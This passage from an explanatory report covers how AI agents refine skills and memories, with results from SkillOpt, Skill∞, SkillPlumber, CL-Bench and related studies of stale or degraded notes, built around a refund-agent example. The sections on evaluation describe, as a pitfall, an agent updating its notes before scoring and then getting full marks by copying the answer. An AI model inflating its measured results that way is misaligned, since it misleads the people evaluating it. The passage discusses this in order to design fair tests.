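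The acceptance test is also less reliable when the selection set is small. Suppose the refund agent is right 76% of the time and an edit has no effect. If each attempt is an independent draw, the edited skill would still score strictly higher on 50 cases about 45% of the time by chance. An edit that lowered the true rate to 66% would pass about 11% of the time with 50 cases, but only about 1% of the time with 200. The test therefore rejects most harmful edits but accepts many that have no effect.

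Some useless text does little harm in a short skill. Damage is more likely over many rounds, as each lucky edit makes the skill a little longer. The slower review and the limit on edits presumably reduce this risk. A lucky score also becomes the score that later edits must beat, so further lucky edits are less likely to pass.

The method also needs a good supply of scored examples. SkillOpt scored 47.5% on SpreadsheetBench with one practice example, not far above the score without a skill, and 78.0% with the full practice set. For the game ALFWorld, Yang and colleagues used 39 practice tasks to find edits and 140 selection tasks to check them.

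### Improving the procedure that improves skills

SkillOpt places the skill directly in the model's context, so it doesn't test whether the agent would open the skill unprompted. In October 2026, Tao and colleagues published Skill∞ (read "skill infinity"), which instead installs each skill as a retailer would and shows the agent only its name and description.

In Skill∞, an agent improves a skill by following another skill, called a meta-skill. The agent reads past attempts, works out why they failed, and writes one or two new versions of the skill. It then tests them and sends each to a reviewer, a separate model session that can't see the agent's reasoning. The reviewer rejects versions that change nothing important, that no agent opens, or that are unusable. The agent can also use this procedure to improve the meta-skill itself.

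Tao and colleagues tested the results on 83 SkillsBench tasks with GPT-6 Luna in Codex, making five attempts per task. They counted an attempt as passed if it earned any reward, so these percentages are not comparable with the earlier SkillsBench percentages.

| Skills used | All 83 tasks | Natural science (14) | Cybersecurity (7) | Finance (9) | Mathematics (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 50.0% | 51.4% | 28.9% | 36.0% |
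| Self-written, not refined | 42.9% | 42.9% | 45.7% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Human-written | 56.4% | 67.1% | 68.6% | 37.8% | 40.0% |
| Skill∞ | 60.7% | 57.1% | 51.4% | 26.7% | 92.0% |

Skill∞ beat the human-written skills overall but did worse than them in natural science, cybersecurity and finance. In finance it did slightly worse than using no skill. A likely reason is that practice can teach an agent which approach works but can't supply a fact missing from the feedback. An agent that doesn't know the official method for estimating floods may fail repeatedly without discovering its name. The task groups are small, especially in mathematics, where five tasks produced much of the difference.

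The overall score was 55.9% before the agent improved its meta-skill. Tao and colleagues attribute most of the later rise to a stricter standard of evidence that the agent wrote into its own procedure. Previously, a fix counted if the revised skill mentioned the problem, but now it counts only if the next attempt makes progress on the failure it was meant to solve.

SkillOpt keeps an edit only if the score rises, but Skill∞ also lets the agent keep a version that ties with the old one if the attempts show progress on the targeted failure. This could save a useful edit whose benefit a small selection set missed, but it also makes it easier for the agent to wrongly conclude that an edit helped, which is why the reviewer works separately. Both systems require an edit to pass a test in a new run before they keep it, a step missing from the self-written skills that didn't help.

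Improving one skill used an average of 8.7 million input tokens, which would cost about $35 at the Opus 5.5 price before discounts for repeated text. That is reasonable for a procedure an agent uses every day but expensive for one it uses twice a year.

### Wrong instructions and ignored ones

When a run fails, the skill may contain a bad instruction, or the agent may have ignored a good one, and each problem needs a different repair. After each run, SkillPlumber, built by Tan and colleagues, has a model label every instruction in the skill as followed, not followed, or not relevant to that run. The model is not given the run's pass or fail result.

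In one SkillPlumber example, an agent adds up a set of orders using a skill that includes an instruction to give the total in US dollars. All the orders are in euros, so the agent doesn't convert the total and fails the test. The instruction was right, so SkillPlumber keeps it and adds that the agent must convert even when every order uses the same currency. A system with no information beyond the failure might have rewritten the rule on rounding instead.

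With up to five revisions per task, SkillPlumber raised the number of tasks GPT-5.5 solved from 90 to 143 out of 207. Without the line-by-line labels, it repaired 19 failures on SkillsBench instead of 24.

Tan and colleagues revised each skill on the same task they scored it on, and stopped as soon as it passed. Some of the 53 extra successes would therefore have come from having more attempts, and the result is weak evidence of how the skills would do on new tasks. Tan and colleagues compare the method to fixing a program until its tests pass, and intend it for skills that an agent reuses on the same task, whereas refunds vary more from one customer to the next.

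Gautam and colleagues similarly distinguish faults of the skill from faults of the agent. If a skill specifies the exact colour code for yellow and the agent uses a different yellow, the agent is at fault and the rule should stay as it is. If the skill only asks for yellow, the code should be added to the rule.

SkillAxe evaluates a skill without needing correct answers, by having a model compare the agent's work with and without the skill and judge which is better. Gautam and colleagues used it to build 22 skills from 200 past spreadsheet tasks, and the agent went from passing 8 of 50 new tasks (16%) to passing 26 (52%). So a model's judgement can substitute for a formal test, at least with spreadsheets, where the model can inspect the formulas and formatting. It has less to inspect when judging refund conversations.

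### Learning skills from real conversations

A company with a deployed agent usually has thousands of conversations but few confirmed answers. *Learning agent skills from production traces* (Komma, Kim and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that starts from those conversations. The system is part of Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building and running agents.

Their opening example is similar to that of the refund agent. A customer asked to cancel a $33 order four hours after placing it, and the agent promised a full refund. The retailer's policy, which was in the agent's prompt, charges $5 for cancellations after two hours, so the refund should have been $28. The software logged no error, and the agent made the same mistake in other conversations that week.

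The system labels a sample of conversations as acceptable or in need of improvement. For each one, a model writes a lesson and must quote the part of the conversation that supports it. The software discards any quote it can't find in the record, and any lesson left without quotes. The model also compares each conversation with others that had the opposite outcome, since two customers rarely ask exactly the same question.

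A planning step then reviews all the lessons and existing skills together and chooses the smallest change that would fix the pattern. Reviewing the whole library matters because libraries are likely to accumulate conflicting content as they grow, according to the survey *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026). For the cancelled order, the result was a section on cancellations in one skill.

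If the company has set up an evaluation, the system scores the new version against the current agent on conversations it did not learn from. Every version also goes through quality checks and a security scan. The system then saves it as a read-only version, and a developer decides whether to use it.

On Microsoft's internal benchmarks, which imitate common business tasks, the learned skills raised scores by 9.2 points on average and by up to 19.9 on new questions. Komma and colleagues give no results from live customers. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) reports that the part of Foundry that proposes such changes was still in preview in November.

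Companies without a scoring method can let the system write one as a list of criteria. In 31 of 35 runs, this list correctly indicated whether the skill helped, but in the other four it would have misled the company. In a smaller project, *Teaching Agents to Teach Themselves* (Kang and Mikolajczyk, 2026), two MIT students working with Microsoft built skills from an agent's past attempts at support tickets. On tickets the students had set aside, the skills nearly doubled the agent's success rate from 32.5%. Attempts that nobody had labelled as successes or failures helped the least.

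When changes are tested on old conversations, some of the original failures may not recur even if the agent is unchanged, because the model's output varies or the data has changed. A new version should get no credit for fixing those. Microsoft's *Turn Agent Insights into Improvements* (2026) describes a related tool that edits an agent's instructions and tool descriptions. It turns each recorded failure into a script for a simulated customer and runs the unchanged agent first to see which failures still happen. Where it has enough conversations, the tool tests on different ones from those it learns from. If no candidate does better, the company keeps the agent it has.

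These test runs use the agent's real tools. If the retailer replayed 50 old refund cases with the live payments tool, once with the current skill and once with an edited one, the agent could send up to 100 refunds to customers who had already received theirs. The retailer would need a copy of the payments tool that rejects a wrong split in the same way but never moves money.

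## Measuring whether the agent has learned

Suppose the refund agent got 76% of requests right in March and 84% in June, after three months of writing notes and editing skills. The notes may have helped, but customers may also have sent fewer awkward requests in June, an employee may have reworded the prompt, or the retailer may have switched to a stronger model. We can't tell from the success rates alone which of these changes caused the improvement.

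### The same agent with its memory wiped

A stateless baseline can. The evaluator runs the same agent on the same tasks a second time and wipes everything it has saved before each one. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built a whole benchmark around this comparison, known as CL-Bench. They call the difference between the two runs the gain:

g_t = r_t (memory kept) − r_t (memory wiped)

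Here r_t is the score on task t. A hard task lowers both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels out, as does the model's general ability.

The wipe should remove the agent's notes, its own edits to skills, any leftover files, and any refunds it recorded in the test copy of the order database. It should leave the prompt and the skills that employees wrote. Otherwise the gain would include the value of the employees' work, which is what SkillsBench measures.

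Now take two agents that each handle the same 200 refund requests.

| Agent | Memory wiped | Memory kept | Gain | Share of the remaining room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78% | 80% | 2 pp | 9% |
| B | 45% | 60% | 15 pp | 27% |

Agent B learned more. Its memory turned 30 failures into successes, while agent A's turned only four, which could easily be chance. But A still handles far more refunds correctly, so the retailer should probably use A today. In Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), the transcript of a talk, Asawa concedes that a weak system can look good on gain because it starts low, and recommends reporting score, gain and cost together. In CL-Bench's task on predicting patients' survival, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest gain of the 12 systems and the lowest score.

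The gain can also be negative. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, cites a test in which the facts changed partway through. An agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. Without the no-memory score, 0.21 might have looked like modest progress.

The success rate captures only part of what an agent learns. If agent A needed ten tool calls per refund with its memory wiped and four with its memory intact, it learned much more than its 2-point gain suggests. Lorica recommends also tracking how often a person has to step in, and notes that an agent can solve 95% of its tasks without getting any better at them.

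### Scoring first and changing the order

To keep the test fair, the evaluator handles each request in a fixed sequence:

1. The agent attempts the request with only what it saved from earlier ones.
2. The evaluator scores the attempt.
3. The agent sees the feedback and may update its notes.

Statisticians call this prequential evaluation. Each request tests the agent before the agent learns from it, so the evaluator doesn't need separate test cases. If steps 2 and 3 were swapped, the agent could read that the correct split was £80 and £40, write it down, and then get full marks for copying it.

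The order of the requests can make an agent seem to improve or get worse when its ability hasn't changed. Agent B's baseline of 45% might consist of 100 card-only refunds, which it gets right 70% of the time, and 100 mixed payments, which it gets right 20% of the time. If all the mixed payments come first, the wiped agent's success rate jumps from 20% to 70% halfway through the test, although it has learned nothing. In the opposite order, its success rate drops from 70% to 20%. Running the baseline on the same requests in the same order reveals both effects.

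The order also affects what the agent actually learns. Suppose B doesn't understand mixed payments until an employee corrects it on one request, and the correction raises its success on later mixed payments from 20% to 50%. If that request comes first, nearly all the others benefit and B reaches 60% overall, the 15-point gain in the table. If it comes last, B gains nothing, and the average gain across all possible orders is about 7 points.

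So a single run showing a 15-point gain may have used the luckiest order, and A's 2 points may have come from an unlucky one. More requests in the same run don't fully solve this, because one early lesson affects every later result. The evaluator has to repeat the whole run in several orders and report the average and the spread. Asawa and colleagues ran almost every system five times on each task, shuffling the order where the task allowed it.

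### Remembering a conversation and doing a job

Researchers test many memory systems on LoCoMo or LongMemEval. Both test how well a system answers questions about what people said in a long history of conversations. Asawa and colleagues point out that LoCoMo measures recall. Neither test measures whether a system gets better at a task with practice.

An agent can have either ability without the other. An agent that searches complete transcripts could report how last month's headphones customer had paid, and still send the whole £150 refund for a tablet to the wrong card because it never connected the two cases. An agent whose only note is the rule about splitting refunds would fail nearly every question about past customers but refund the tablet correctly.

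A system may recall new information without being able to use it. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* lists abilities that existing tests miss, such as updating stale beliefs, combining new facts with old knowledge, and bringing up a fact when it is only implicitly relevant.

A test of real tasks can become a recall test if the tasks are repeated unchanged. Suppose the agent saves "order 4417: £80 to card, £40 to gift card" and the evaluator sends order 4417 again. The agent scores full marks without having learned anything it could use for the next customer. A repeated task should therefore need the same rule but have different details. According to *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), Continual-ARC does this by bringing each puzzle back with an input that no stored answer fits.

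### How CL-Bench works

CL-Bench consists of six tasks, each a sequence of related problems, with 301 problems in all.

| Task | Problems | What the agent can discover | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a product database | 40 | Where the data is and how each product group stores it | Share of a 15-query budget left after a correct answer |
| Fixing bugs in two software projects | 19 | Where the relevant code and tests are | Share of a 40-step budget left after a correct fix |
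| Mapping radio transmitters | 90 | The full set of channels, including silent ones | Overlap between the reported and true channels |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates shared by groups of products and cities | Accuracy of the forecast |
| Predicting survival from a fictional disease | 20 | The causes behind five biased studies | Improvement over one flat estimate for everyone |
| Playing poker | 120 | The fixed strategies of three types of opponent | Profit per hand |

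Asawa and colleagues set three requirements for every task. A system that hasn't learned anything must score well below the maximum. The problems must share a structure that the agent can discover but couldn't have learned in training. And each problem must produce observations that help with later ones. A series of problems from an ordinary benchmark would fail the second requirement, since solving one competition mathematics problem does little to help with the next. Two or three experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that practice should help.

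The database task is the closest to the refund agent's situation. For example, the agent might have to count the verified purchases in the electronics data. An agent seeing the database for the first time needs two or three queries to find the right table and column, while one that noted both earlier needs a single query. After question 20, a migration renames a table, adds a price column and splits dates into year and month columns, so some of the agent's notes become wrong. The poker task tests retention differently, by bringing back earlier opponents with newly dealt cards.

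To compare tasks with different scales, Asawa and colleagues use the same normalised gain as SkillsBench, but with each task's own maximum instead of 100%. In the radio task, all 12 systems scored 0.22 per scan with their memory wiped, because a single scan shows only the transmitters that are active at that moment. GPT-5.4 scored 0.51 with its full history, so its normalised gain was about 0.29 out of a possible 0.78, or 38%.

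### Plain history against memory systems

The simplest system tested only keeps the entire history in the context. The others are a notepad that the model rewrites as it goes; Mem0, which automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant; ACE, which keeps separate entries with counters; and the programming agents Claude Code and Codex, which summarise long conversations.

The table groups the 12 combinations by model. The normalised score is zero for stateless GPT-5.4, so a negative score means a system did worse with its memory than GPT-5.4 did without any.

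| Model | System | Normalised score | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain history | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain history | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.30 |
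| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 6.6% | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Plain history | 10.2% | 19.5% | $49.60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Plain history | 8.0% | 16.4% | $7.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | −0.2% | 9.4% | $13.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plain history | −5.6% | 6.2% | $15.20 |

Plain history with Sonnet 4.6 scored highest and gained the most, but it achieved only a quarter of the possible gain. ACE cost more than three times as much as plain history on the same model and gained less than half as much.

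But plain history's lead is less clear than Asawa and colleagues' summary suggests. On GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as plain history at the same cost, and on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad beat plain history. The plain-history result on GPT-5.4 also has a wide error margin of ±9.1 points.

Learning varied widely between tasks, which is not visible in the averages. All 12 systems gained on the radio, database and sales tasks, but seven did worse with memory than without it on the survival task, and five did worse with it on poker. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the unit of betting) over 120 hands when it started each hand with no memory, but only 115 when it kept a notepad. The survival task may be close to unlearnable for these systems, since the agent never sees its score and can only check whether its estimates agree across studies.

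### Why the memory systems did worse

Asawa and colleagues found that agents often overreacted to the latest result. In one furniture forecast, an agent scored 0.945, decided it had overestimated sales in New York, and predicted flat sales of a bed frame for five years. That forecast scored 0.936, so the agent decided it had now underestimated sales and predicted growth of about 16% a year for the same bed frame. A person would probably have chosen a forecast between the two.

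Other agents had useful notes but didn't apply them. By the fifteenth patient study, one agent had data from earlier studies on factors that the new study didn't measure. It decided that 28 of the 36 patient groups belonged to some other study and gave all 28 the same estimate, which earned it almost nothing.

In the talk, Asawa suggests two possible reasons why storing notes in files could make this worse. A model that has written down a belief may be too confident in it to revise it when new evidence arrives, and processing more text adds irrelevant material to the context. Asawa calls this intuition and says a full answer would require a closer look at the failures.

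Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, provide more direct evidence that stored text can do harm. They froze the notes or skills that four systems had written partway through three CL-Bench tasks, split them into single claims, and removed one claim at a time:

effect of a claim = average score with all claims − average score without that one

A claim counted as harmful only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its effect was below zero. If no claim had any effect, about 2.5% would count as harmful by chance. The observed share ranged from 12% for Mem0 on the database task to 33% for Trace2Skill, the method that writes skills without testing them. The test probably misses some harmful claims, because removing one of two notes that contain the same error may change nothing.

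The benchmark also favours plain history because its longest task has only 120 problems. If recording a refund takes 8,000 tokens, 125 refunds would fill a million-token window, and a busy retailer might process that many in a morning. Asawa and colleagues want to add longer sequences, where plain history may do worse, but these would cost more to run.

### Results since June

The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page lists the same 12 systems as the paper and no model newer than Opus 4.7. Its figures differ slightly from the paper's. On the leaderboard, Mem0 with GPT-5.4 has a gain of 22.4%, compared with 18.9% for plain history.

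Huang and Ma ran a new memory system, RIKA, on all six tasks. It stores a claim at once if the feedback directly showed it to be true, but stores a generalisation only once the pieces of evidence for it outnumber those against it by at least three. For the refund agent, RIKA would store "the tool rejected £120 on this order" immediately, while "the tool always rejects refunds above the card payment" would have to wait.

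| Model | Plain history | Best older memory system | RIKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.183 | 0.140 (Mem0) | 0.232 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.074 | 0.049 (Mem0) | 0.141 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.043 | 0.082 (ACE) | 0.163 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.084 | 0.084 (Mem0) | 0.130 |

The scores are normalised averages over five runs. Plain history still matched or beat the older systems on three of the four models, but RIKA beat plain history on all four. That suggests the older systems lost because they stored too many unreliable claims, and that a selective memory can do better than keeping everything. On the radio task with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, RIKA scored 0.23 and plain history scored 0.52.

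The benchmark's first requirement may also hold less well for newer models. In Anthropic's runs on the database task, Opus 5.5 scored higher than Opus 5 without any memory. A larger test, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), groups workplace tasks into levels, and in its main setting an agent must pass each level before attempting the next.

### How a test can give the wrong answer

Some mistakes make an agent seem to learn more than it did, others less, and several can do either.

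| Mistake | Effect on the measured learning |
|---|---|
| The stored text contains answers to the test tasks | Too high |
| The agent updates its notes before the evaluator scores it | Too high |
| Files or records survive the baseline's wipe | Too low |
| The evaluator uses only one task order | Either way, and too high if they pick the best of several |
| The baseline runs only once | Either way |
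| The two runs use different harnesses | Either way |
| The cost leaves out writing and reviewing the notes | Benefit looks too large |

Harness changes are easy to overlook because the model stays the same. If the retailer turns on memory in the same week that it adds a tool for looking up payment methods, it may attribute the tool's gains to the notes. Harness changes can also lower performance. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* added tools, skills and specialist agents in stages while carrying no experience forward, and performance on earlier tasks fell by up to 34.7%. Memory can change how an agent works. In one Continual-ARC comparison, an agent called its code tool 15.4 times per puzzle with memory off and 2.7 times with it on, so a poor result with memory may partly reflect the agent doing less testing.

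CL-Bench itself runs its baseline only once, so its error margins for gain leave out the luck in the baseline. In poker, GPT-5.4 won 96 big blinds with plain history and 81 with a notepad. The baselines, which are the same two systems with their memory wiped, should be almost the same agent, but they won 134 and 81. Plain history therefore has a gain of −38 and the notepad a gain of zero, although plain history won more.

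Huang and Ma instead average five stateless runs and use the result as the baseline for every system on the same model. This choice also affects the measured result. On GPT-5.4, Mem0's score of 73 big blinds is 17 below that of its own wiped version and 60 below the shared baseline.

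## Keeping memories and skills correct as things change

Suppose the retailer shortens its return window from 30 days to 14 on 1 September, and an employee changes the number in the agent's prompt that morning. In July the agent had saved a note that was correct at the time: "Order delivered 15 to 30 days ago: still in time, so refund it." When a customer writes in 20 days after delivery, the search finds the note and the harness puts it in the context, next to the prompt with its 14-day rule. The agent may follow either the note or the prompt.

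Stored text can also be wrong when the agent first writes it, or lose useful details as a model repeatedly revises it. These errors are accidental, unlike the planted entries that a later section covers. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) treat an agent's reliability as changing over its lifetime even when its weights are frozen, because the agent keeps compressing its history, searching a growing store and revising facts.

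### Lessons that were wrong from the start

An agent can draw the wrong lesson from a real event. For example, after one rejected payment, it might note that the tool never sends more than £80 to a card. A later customer due a £300 refund by card would then get four payments instead of one. The customer still receives the right total, so the success rate stays the same, but the agent takes more steps and costs more to run.

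Other wrong notes lower the success rate directly. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) describes a model that read about a person's plan to build an academy and stored that she was already building it. The refund agent would make the same mistake if it recorded the headphones as returned when the customer had only said they might send them back next week. In an experiment with three models, replacing a correct memory with a distorted one raised failure rates by 84 to 93 percentage points.

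Some errors in notes come from what the model learned in training. *StaleBench* (2026) tests notes on facts that change over time, such as which team a cyclist rides for. About a quarter of the top notes GLM-4.6 wrote named a year after 2020, beyond the period the source text covered. A model answering from these notes was right 61.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% when it used a smaller model's notes. The refund agent could similarly add the common 30-day limit to a note about a shop that allows 14 days.

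A note that was wrong from the start hurts the agent's performance from the first session that loads it. Comparing the agent with a copy whose memory has been wiped can therefore reveal the problem early, as long as the test includes a case the note affects.

### Lessons that the world has overtaken

A saved note can help an agent for months before it goes out of date. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, had an agent do each task six times in simulated apps for payments, contacts, music and email. They compared a version where nothing changed with one where they altered the database after the third attempt, so that the right answer was different, and gave the agent no sign of it. For example, the agent might have saved a friend's payment address that it found through a phone number, and that number now belonged to somebody else.

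The table covers attempts four to six on 700 tasks, using the model Qwen3.8-27B. The agent in the last row repeats a few lookups before using a note.

| Agent | Success, nothing changed | Success, after the change | Cost per success, nothing changed | Cost per success, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 72.4% | 68.9% | $0.033 | $0.035 |
| Reuses its notes | 83.4% | 18.4% | $0.014 | $0.063 |
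| Checks its notes first | 80.7% | 70.6% | $0.012 | $0.023 |

Before the change, the agent that reused its notes scored 11 points higher than the one with no memory, at less than half the cost. After the change, it scored about 50 points lower and cost almost twice as much. This is a worst case because the answer to every task changed, whereas most of a retailer's notes would stay correct. On these figures, reusing notes beats having no memory until about 18% of the notes in use are out of date.

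The success rate can also hide the most expensive errors. On tasks that required an action such as a payment, the agent with notes succeeded more often after the change than the agent without memory (43.3% versus 37.1%), because its notes helped it finish within the step limit. But it acted on the wrong target, for instance by paying the wrong person, in 143 of 849 attempts, while the agent without memory did so once. A retailer should count wrong payments separately from successes.

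Skills go out of date too. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) tests agents that have learned skills for using websites. When the sites changed so that some of the learned actions no longer worked, the success rate fell from 41.0% to 18.7%, the average number of steps rose from 8.5 to 12.0, and the share of skill calls that failed rose from 9.8% to 27.6%. When only the sites' appearance changed, the success rate fell much less, to 35.2%.

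An outdated instruction sometimes changes only the number of steps an agent takes. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), programming agents had instructions with an outdated test command. The command ran no tests, but the software reported a pass. The agents still fixed the bugs, but Claude Sonnet made about two more tool calls per run, a third more than with a correct command. This result was exploratory, and the other model's runs varied too much to show a difference.

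The outdated note about the return window might not show up in any of these numbers. The payments tool would accept a refund on day 20, the agent would take no extra steps, and the customer would be pleased. An evaluation would also miss the error if it still scored its 50 past refunds against the outcomes that were correct in July. Ren and Zhang had this problem because the stored answers in the benchmark they built on predated the change, so they had to work out new answers for the altered databases.

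Adding a new note about the 14-day limit would not be enough, because a search for "return window" would find both the old note and the new one. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) finds that errors from outdated facts fall to about zero when the software removes the old value as the new one arrives. In the test that Bronsdon cites, the agent that did worse with memory than without it also only ever added entries.

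A model may use an outdated value even when given the right evidence. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash received all the relevant evidence for 306 questions and got 36 wrong. Two model judges attributed 16 of these failures to an outdated state, although human annotators tended to use that label less often.

### Checking a note before using it

Ren and Zhang's method stores each note with the lookups that justified it and their results. Before the agent reuses a note, software repeats the lookups without calling the model. The agent uses the note if every result matches, and otherwise solves the task from scratch.

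The July note would include a check that the return window is still 30 days. From 1 September the check would find 14 days, and the agent would drop the note. This works only if the retailer keeps the limit in a database or settings file that the software can read, not just in the prompt.

A check costs something each time, and when most notes have expired it is cheaper to solve every task afresh. Checking is cheaper than working without memory when

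C_verify < p · (C_solve − C_reuse)

where p is the probability that the note is still valid and the other terms are the costs of checking, solving from scratch and reusing the note. Suppose solving costs 10 cents and reusing costs 3. If 90% of notes are still valid, a check is worth up to 6.3 cents. If only 20% are, it is worth 1.4 cents. Skipping the check is cheaper still until a note turns out to be wrong, and one mistaken £120 refund would pay for thousands of checks.

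A check can detect changes only in the data it covers. For questions such as "which is my most played song?", the checks covered only the few songs that had ranked highest. The researchers made 18 changes that each moved a lower-ranked song to the top, and these checks missed all of them. Checking the whole list caught all 18 but took 27.6 lookups on average instead of 8.8.

People also had to write the checks for the 700 tasks. On 87 unfamiliar tasks, where the model wrote its own checks, the agent succeeded 55.9% of the time after the change, compared with 55.2% with no memory, and each success cost 23% less. The model's own checks therefore protected the agent from stale notes, but the main benefit of the notes was lower cost.

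Expiry dates need no lookups. Ren and Zhang tested them on sequences of ten attempts in which changes came at irregular times. When notes expired after two, three or four attempts, the agent succeeded 66% to 70% of the time after a change. It succeeded 89% of the time with a version of the checking method that also showed it what had changed. In periods without changes, when notes were still good, the agent made about seven model calls per attempt with the shortest expiry date and about one with the checking method.

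A tool's owner can make saved advice easier to check. *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory* (2026) proposes that a tool attach a version stamp to the advice in its error messages, so that an agent can discard saved advice when the version changes. The payments provider could do this for the refund agent, but the retailer can't require it to.

### Details that rewriting wears away

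Many memory systems have a model revise the stored lessons after each new batch of work, and the lessons can get worse even when the rules they describe stay the same. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, followed such systems over many updates. On a simulated shopping site, an agent succeeded 64% of the time with lessons from 8 examples but 20% of the time with lessons from 128, the same as with no memory.

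The clearest test used 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without help. The model went through them again with the correct solutions, updating its lessons after each puzzle. After repeated rounds, it solved only about half of them. When it instead wrote lessons about all 19 at once, it still solved every puzzle, so the repeated updating caused the decline.

Stronger models that managed their own notes followed a similar path on new puzzles.

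| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | Score after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Claude Sonnet 5 still ended 8 points above where it began. Chance would produce some fall from the best score, since that is the highest of several noisy measurements, but it is unlikely to explain drops of 22 points.

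Zhang and colleagues then changed what an update could do. GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% when it could rewrite old lessons, 64.0% when it could only add and delete them, and 76.6% when it kept the raw records and wrote no lessons. Rewriting tends to remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. In the refund agent's memory, "if the retailer owes a full refund, send each part back to the method it came from" could become "split refunds between payment methods". A customer owed £20 for a damaged box would then get two payments of £10. The agent's success rate would slowly fall, and the retailer would pay for every rewrite.

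Raw records worked well for puzzles because a puzzle's rules never change, so old records stay correct. The result is therefore consistent with the poor scores of memories that only add entries. At a retailer, where information changes, an agent needs the original records and a way to keep outdated ones out of its context.

Skills can also get worse as models rewrite them. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), models rewrote skills for 30 rounds with no information about whether the changes helped. On SkillsBench, GPT-5.6-Luna's pass rate fell from 39.9% to 26.7% and GPT-6.1-Sol's from 52.9% to 40.2%. The rewritten skills did worse in all 16 full evaluations of GPT-5.6-Luna and all four of GPT-6.1-Sol. An acceptance test like SkillOpt's would probably have prevented much of this decline.

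An agent can also lose old lessons when its work changes. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.6 Flash streams of tasks whose type changed every 50 tasks. They compared three ways of learning from experience, which raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 to 3.7 percentage points by the end of a stream. The method with the largest gain, GEPA, rewrites a section of the prompt that the model reads for every task. When the work in one stream turned to other tools, GEPA shortened seven sections about databases from 3,386 characters to 1,034, and a 4-point gain on one database had disappeared by the end.

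In another stream, the early requests lacked a detail that the agent had to ask for. The later requests were complete, and the test penalised needless questions. With GEPA, the agent learned to ask in 29.8% of the incomplete cases. After the complete requests, it asked in only 11.2% of the incomplete cases, and its accuracy on them fell by 13 points. The same could happen to the refund agent after Christmas. In January, many people return gifts without an order number, so it learns to ask for one. In February, nearly everyone includes the number, so it learns to stop asking.

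ReasoningBank stores memories separately, without overwriting any, and fetches the most similar one. But the complete and incomplete requests were worded almost identically, and by the end it fetched a memory from a complete request for 52% of the incomplete ones. A similarity search can't reliably separate the two, but a rule that begins "WHEN the order number is missing" can.

### Changing only what is out of date

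When the return window changes, the retailer could have a model write the refund skill again from the new policy. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (2026) describes how this can lose earlier corrections, using the example of a company that changes its expense limit to $300. Employees had corrected the old skill, for example on whether the limit includes the exact amount, but nobody had added those corrections to the policy. The new skill lacks them, so people have to fix the same mistakes again. The retailer might likewise lose the line about finding the serial number on the product and not the box.

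Correcting a fact in memory can leave errors behind, because the agent may have saved conclusions drawn from the old version. For example, under a 30-day return limit, it might have noted that orders that arrived on 24 December can be returned until 23 January. If the limit changes to 14 days, that date should become 7 January. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tested 462 questions after such a correction. Accuracy was 90.7% when the source fact was corrected but the old conclusion stayed in memory, and 99.6% when the conclusion was also removed.

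*Agent Skills Under Change* (2026) presents a method that finds the parts of a skill affected by a change, checks what depends on them, and replays tasks before accepting the edit. If the replay fails, the method can restore the earlier version. Across four series of updates, every skill it produced passed the checks, compared with 87.5% when a model rewrote the whole skill each time. The method also used 95.6% fewer tokens.

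Models often misjudge what to edit. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) gives agents the official changes from 105 software releases and has them update the matching skills. Six leading agents scored between 29.9% and 69.7%, because they missed outdated text or changed text that was still right. In *StaleBench*, one method had a model review the five closest stored facts whenever a new one arrived. The model deleted facts that the new fact didn't affect, and for 13.3% of facts, the search results no longer contained any version.

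### A maintenance routine and what it costs

For the refund agent, these findings suggest five habits:

1. **Record the source and date of each entry.** This takes about 30 tokens. Loading 200 entries with these labels would add 6,000 tokens to a call, or 2.4 cents at the price of Claude Opus 5.5, so the harness should keep the labels outside the context where it can. Labels alone do little. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), models that could inspect only a few sources often relied on an outdated entry even though a link led to its source.
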